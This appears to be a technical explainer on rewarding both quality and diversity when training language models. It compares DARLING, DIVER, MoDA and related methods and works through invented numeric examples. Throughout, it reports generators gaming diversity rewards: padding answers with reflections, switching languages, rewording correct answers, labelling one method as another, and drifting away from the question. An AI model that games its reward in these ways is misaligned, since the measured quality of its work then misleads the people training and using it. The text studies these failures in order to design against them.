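### Adding or multiplying quality and diversity

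DQO adds its diversity bonus to the quality reward, while the main alternative is to multiply the two. The table compares both approaches on four invented outputs. When the diversity measure compares wording, the outputs score 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, from top to bottom. When it compares methods, the reworded answer's score drops to 0.2 and the others stay the same.

| Output | Quality | Quality + 2 × diversity, by wording | Quality × diversity, by wording | Quality × diversity, by method |
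|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and unusual | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, usual method and wording | 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Correct, usual method, reworded | 1 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| New method, correct 70% of the time | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

With addition, the wrong answer gets a higher reward than an ordinary correct one. Multiplication prevents this because the wrong answer's score for correctness is zero. But a correct answer that has only been reworded still gets four times the reward of the original, and more than the new method. The new method gets the highest reward only in the last column, which uses a different measure.

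Addition can also keep wrong answers from winning if the weight is small enough, which in this example means below about 1.4. But a suitable weight is hard to find. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that a weight of 1 gave only a modest gain in diversity, while weights of 10 and 100 gave larger gains but made the model's varied answers less accurate.

Multiplying the quality score by the diversity score avoids the need for a weight, but quality scores must not be negative, or a bad answer would earn more by being a duplicate. And if every answer in a group has the same solution, all their diversity scores are zero, so correct and incorrect answers earn the same reward. That makes multiplication a poor fit for tasks with only one good solution.

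### DARLING's comparison with word overlap

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply a quality reward by a diversity reward in a method called DARLING. For each prompt, the generator writes eight answers. An answer's diversity is the share of the other seven that a trained classifier labels as not equivalent to it.

They also tried adding the two rewards, after putting both on the same scale. The results were close, with 5.23 distinct answers on NoveltyBench for addition and 5.49 for multiplication. They chose multiplication mainly because it doesn't need a weight to balance the two rewards.

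Changing the diversity measure made a larger difference. One version replaced the classifier with a score equal to the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in the group. The first two rows of the table are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general assistant model, and the last two are averages over four maths competitions for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Result | Before training | Quality reward only | Quality × word runs | Quality × classifier |
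|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate in AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o | 31.9% | 48.7% | 53.8% | 55.2% |
| Distinct answers, NoveltyBench | 5.28 | 2.08 | 3.59 | 5.49 |
| Maths problems solved at the first attempt | 14.3% | 23.4% | 22.5% | 26.9% |
| Maths problems solved within 128 attempts | 50.2% | 53.4% | 54.5% | 61.0% |

In maths, the word-run reward led to padding even though the method multiplies rewards together. The generator switched languages or added reflections after its final answer. In one case, it gave the answer 8, then described what it had learned, which similar problems it expected and how it would rate the question's difficulty.

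A generator can raise its word-run score by adding text that appears in no other answer. Suppose a correct solution has 100 four-word runs, of which 20 appear in no other answer. Its diversity score is 0.2. If the generator adds a reflection with 300 new runs, the score rises to 320/400, or 0.8. The reward also quadruples, because the answer is still correct.

The classifier's advantage on NoveltyBench is weaker evidence than it looks. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels as the benchmark's own classifier, so the two probably share errors. They also removed GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify tiny, noisy differences in reward, and part of the gain came from that change. With the division left in, DARLING scored only 3.35. The maths results are more convincing, because the number of problems solved doesn't depend on any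 diversity classifier.

Nobody counted how many different methods the maths model used. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained the maths classifier on labels from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which was instructed to label two solutions that share an approach as different if they differ in an important intermediate step. The classifier's 89% accuracy measures agreement with those labels, not with human judgments.

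The sample answers mix real variety with restyling. One user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets and said that the reasoning wasn't needed. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with DARLING, it named three shops in four answers, each with a long explanation, and gave different reasons the two times it recommended Bellroy. Li, Zhang and colleagues regard those two answers as meaningfully distinct, but for a user who only wanted the name of a shop, the answer is the same and the differing reasons are padding.

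### Paying for diversity only when the answer is good enough

DIVER, the method in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, adds a bonus but pays it only for correct answers:

$$r' = r + \lambda\,\min(d,\sigma)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$$

Here r is the reward for correctness, d is the answer's diversity, σ is a cap and λ is the weight. The last factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers added this factor because diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness, especially on hard problems. When they gave the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, test accuracy fell sharply.

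The DIVER paper also offers a proof that the bonus cannot change which policies are best, whatever its weight, but the proof relies on a result that requires the total bonus to be the same for every complete answer. DIVER's total bonus is the answer's own diversity score, which varies. In the invented example above, a weight of 2 is enough for a wrong answer to earn a higher reward than a correct one. The protection therefore comes from giving the bonus only to correct answers, as the accuracy results also suggest.

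With this condition, DIVER's average score on six maths benchmarks was 42.3 when it rewarded different wording and 43.0 when it rewarded different equations. A comparable method without a diversity reward scored 40.7. However, Lee and colleagues found that the same reward for different wording reduced the number of approaches their models used. A diversity reward may help a model learn to solve more problems without giving it more ways to solve each one.

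Many tasks have no checker for correctness. MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, uses a quality gate instead. Before training, the original model writes five answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The threshold for that prompt is

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s})$$

where the three s terms are the lowest, highest and average scores, and α controls how strict the gate is. An answer receives a diversity bonus only if it scores at least τ. If the five scores run from 2 to 8 with an average of 5, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5.

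MoDA sets the threshold separately for each prompt, so that answers to hard prompts, where every answer scores low, can still earn a diversity bonus. But the threshold here is below the original model's average, so passing it doesn't guarantee a good answer. MoDA therefore also rewards quality directly, up to a limit, so that very high scores don't outweigh the diversity bonus.

Like DIVER's correctness condition, the gate still lets through a good answer that the generator has only reworded.

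### Capping the bonus

DIVER caps the reward an answer can get for being different, so once an answer reaches the cap, further padding or rewording does not increase its reward. DIVER also lowers the diversity weight λ during training, to encourage exploration early and accuracy later.

A cap applies to real variety too, so a low one can leave new methods with less reward than the usual one. Suppose the usual method is always right and earns 1 with no bonus, while a new method is right 70% of the time. With λ = 1 and a cap of 0.3, the new method earns at most 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91 on average, even if the diversity measure is perfect. It needs a bonus of about 0.43 to match the usual method. Rewording the usual method loses no accuracy, so any bonus above zero increases its reward if the measure counts the rewording as different.

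Lowering the cap reduces the reward for surface variation, but it may remove the reward for a harder method first. A cap is most useful against tricks that need a lot of extra text, and it can't replace a measure that detects rewordings.

### Paying each output for what it adds

A diversity score for a whole group doesn't show which outputs made it diverse. If every output receives that score as a bonus, the group's average reward rises by the same amount, so the bonus cancels out when GRPO subtracts the average from each output's reward.

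*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* solves this by comparing the group's score with and without each output:

$$b_i = \log\frac{\det(L+I)}{\det(L_{-i}+I)}$$

L is the matrix of similarities between the outputs' embeddings, L₋ᵢ is the same matrix without output i, and I is the identity matrix. The determinant (det) grows as the embeddings point in more independent directions, so an output whose embedding points the same way as the others adds little to it.

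Suppose a group contains three identical outputs and one unrelated one. The determinant is 8 for the whole group, 4 without the unrelated output, and 6 without one of the copies. The unrelated output therefore gets a reward of log(8/4), or 0.69, and each copy gets log(8/6), or 0.29.

This bonus rewards the right output only if the embeddings reflect the solution. If the group contains four rewordings of one solution and the embedding model gives each pair a similarity of 0.5, each rewording earns 0.56, about 80% of what a completely unrelated output would earn.

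The identity matrix stops the logarithm from falling to minus infinity when two outputs coincide. In a test on general instructions, reducing its weight to a tenth raised the share of distinct four-word runs from 0.69 to 0.96 but lowered the quality score from 6.56 to 3.44. Penalizing similarity too heavily can therefore reduce quality even when the reward includes a quality term.

They also compared the determinant with average pairwise distance by asking trained models to recommend a city 100 times. The model trained on quality alone recommended Tokyo 97 times. Adding a bonus for average distance produced four cities, with New Orleans and Asheville making up 85 of the answers. Using the determinant instead produced 11 cities, though Budapest, Chiang Mai and New Orleans still made up 86 of the answers. The number of cities is a good check here because it was not part of the reward.

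MoDA rewards each answer for its distance from its nearest neighbour in a group of six. If two of the six are identical and the rest are unrelated, each copy gets no bonus, whereas an average distance would give it four fifths of the full bonus. Neither method compares outputs with earlier batches, so a generator could still reuse old outputs without losing any of the bonus unless the designer adds something like R-Diverse's memory penalty.

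### Penalising length and format tricks

A length penalty lowers the reward for padding. In the word-run example, the 300 extra runs raised the reward by 0.6, so the penalty would have to be at least 0.2 per 100 runs to cancel the gain. But a new method may also need a longer explanation, and the penalty would lower its reward too.

DIVER tested a length penalty while giving the diversity bonus to all answers, including wrong ones. The penalty stopped responses from growing very long, but accuracy stayed poor. The reward still favored unusual wrong answers if they were short.

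MoDA penalizes excessive length, answering in a different language from the prompt, and formatting problems, including leaving the assigned role's label in the answer. The researchers report that without the language penalty, the model sometimes mixed languages and quality fell. Language tricks also appeared with DARLING's word-run reward, so they are worth checking for in any design that rewards different wording.

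Penalties like these work best on tricks that are easy to define. A designer can count words or detect a change of language, but has no simple way to measure the difference between a farm exercise and a car-park exercise.

### Rewarding rare methods

If a judge can group solutions by method, the reward can favour methods the generator rarely uses. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) does this for problem-solving. A language-model judge receives the problem and all the generator's attempts at once, and groups attempts that share a high-level idea. Training then gives more weight to correct attempts from small groups.

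A simplified version shows how this can reverse the narrowing that ordinary training causes. Suppose four of ten attempts use a common correct method, three use a less common one and three are wrong. Dividing each correct attempt's reward by the number of attempts that use the same method gives 1/4 for the common method and 1/3 for the less common one, while wrong attempts get 0. The average reward is 0.2, so the advantages of the two correct methods are 0.05 and 0.133. In the equation from Sinha and colleagues, the change in the common method's lead is then 0.4 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.133 = −0.02, so the lead shrinks, whereas with equal rewards it grew by 0.03.

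The same weighting increases the reward a generator can gain from the judge's mistakes. If five correct attempts use algebra, each receives 1/5. If the judge mistakes a reworded algebra solution for a new method, that attempt receives 1.

Rewarding rare wording is a poor way to get different solutions. Two of the papers tested an older method that gives higher rewards to responses the model was unlikely to write. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* reports that on GSM8K, this method raised the share of distinct four-word runs from 0.32 to 0.86 but lowered the share of problems solved within ten attempts from 87.9% to 80.4%. In DARLING's tests on the 8B model, it produced 3.53 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 for the classifier.

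### Assigning a method or mode in advance

Before the generator writes anything, designers can also tell it how each output should differ. One attempt at a problem might have to use algebra and another geometry. The generator then practises both, even if it would almost never choose geometry on its own.

A generator asked for geometry can label an algebraic solution as geometric. Suppose algebra is right 90% of the time and geometry 60%. Algebra labelled as geometry then gets an average reward of 0.9, and real geometry gets 0.6. If a judge gives zero to every fake it detects, it has to detect more than a third of them before real geometry scores higher. If it also wrongly rejects 10% of the real geometry, it has to detect more than 40% of the fakes.

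These figures assume that the method suits the problem. Some problems have no sensible geometric solution, and a generator required to produce one will either fail or present another kind of solution as geometric. The designer should therefore assign only methods shown to work on that kind of problem.

MoDA prompts the model with "You are role 1" through "You are role 6" instead of naming methods, and rewards each role's answer for being far from the other five. The numbers mean nothing at first, so the roles have to become different through training. Leaving out the role gives ordinary answers, which is useful for questions with only one good answer.

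Both the roles and the diversity reward seem to matter. The untrained model produced much less variety when given the same role numbers, and MoDA's embedding distance was 77% higher than that model's. Training with only one role gave a smaller gain, as did detailed personas and an instruction to begin each answer with a particular word.

When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model gave 40 different shades after training, up from 18 before. A list of shades is easy to check by hand, so this is good evidence of real variety on a simple task.

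Another example is less clear. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles produced six different books, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The model seems to have found several of these by starting with similar words, and not all of them are obvious choices for a list of top books.

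Numbered roles can also differ only in style, with one always using lists and another always opening with a question. A classifier could then identify every role even if their ideas were the same, as with DIAYN's postures. Stripping the formatting, opening phrases and role numbers before judging the answers would reveal whether the roles differ only in style.

### When training adapts to the new measure

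Once a better content measure is part of the reward, the generator can learn to exploit that measure too. MoDA's results suggest how large this effect can be. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with its optional reasoning step off and on. Infinite-Chat is a collection of open-ended prompts, and the discriminator is a separate model that predicts whether two answers differ in meaning.

| Model | Embedding distance, Infinite-Chat | Discriminator score, Infinite-Chat | Embedding distance, NoveltyBench | Quality, NoveltyBench |
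|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, reasoning off | 0.132 | 0.400 | 0.224 | 4.58 |
| MoDA, reasoning off | 0.482 | 0.472 | 0.470 | 5.47 |
| Original, reasoning on | 0.136 | 0.400 | 0.258 | 4.90 |
| MoDA, reasoning on | 0.909 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 3.39 |

With reasoning off, diversity and quality both improved. With reasoning on, embedding distance rose much further, to 0.909, but quality on NoveltyBench fell well below the original model's. If the distance is the usual 1 minus cosine similarity, answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of about 0.09. Answers to one question normally share at least a topic, so some of these may have drifted away from the question.

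The quality figure that *Forty Shades of Blue* reports for Infinite-Chat is the model's accuracy on general benchmarks, measured without assigned roles, so it doesn't show whether the varied answers are good. The discriminator's results indicate that the answers became more different, but an answer can also be different because it ignores the question.

A team has three main ways to limit this kind of over-optimisation, and the evidence for them is uneven.

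**Updating the measure.** The team can have people or a stronger judge label pairs that the measure scored as different, then retrain it on the pairs it got wrong. DQO, DARLING, DIVER and MoDA all use a fixed measure, so their results don't show whether this would help. Updates need new labels for what counts as the same solution, because DIAYN's classifier learns throughout training and can still reward tiny differences. Updating the measure also changes the reward partway through a run, which makes earlier and later diversity scores hard to compare.

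The reward could combine several measures of diversity and give the bonus only when an output scores as new on all of them. If two measures each accept 20% of rewordings and their errors are independent, only 4% pass both, but if they make the same errors, 20% still pass. The stricter rule can also reject more real alternatives. If each measure wrongly rejects 10% of them, the combination rejects 10% when the errors are the same and 19% when they are independent.

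DIVER tested a version that combines wording and equations. It scored 43.1 on the maths benchmarks, compared with 43.0 for equations alone, and 58.8 on tests outside maths, compared with 58.4 for wording alone. These gains in accuracy are small, and DIVER did not test whether the combination was harder to hack. Combining two embedding models may help even less. DQO's results hardly changed when one embedding model was swapped for another, which gives no sign that the models make different mistakes.

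A measure kept out of the reward can reveal hacking, as the code embedding did for R-Zero, but it doesn't prevent it.

If a team can do only one of the three, it should keep one measure out of the reward. Without that measure, the team can't reliably tell whether updating or combining the others worked.
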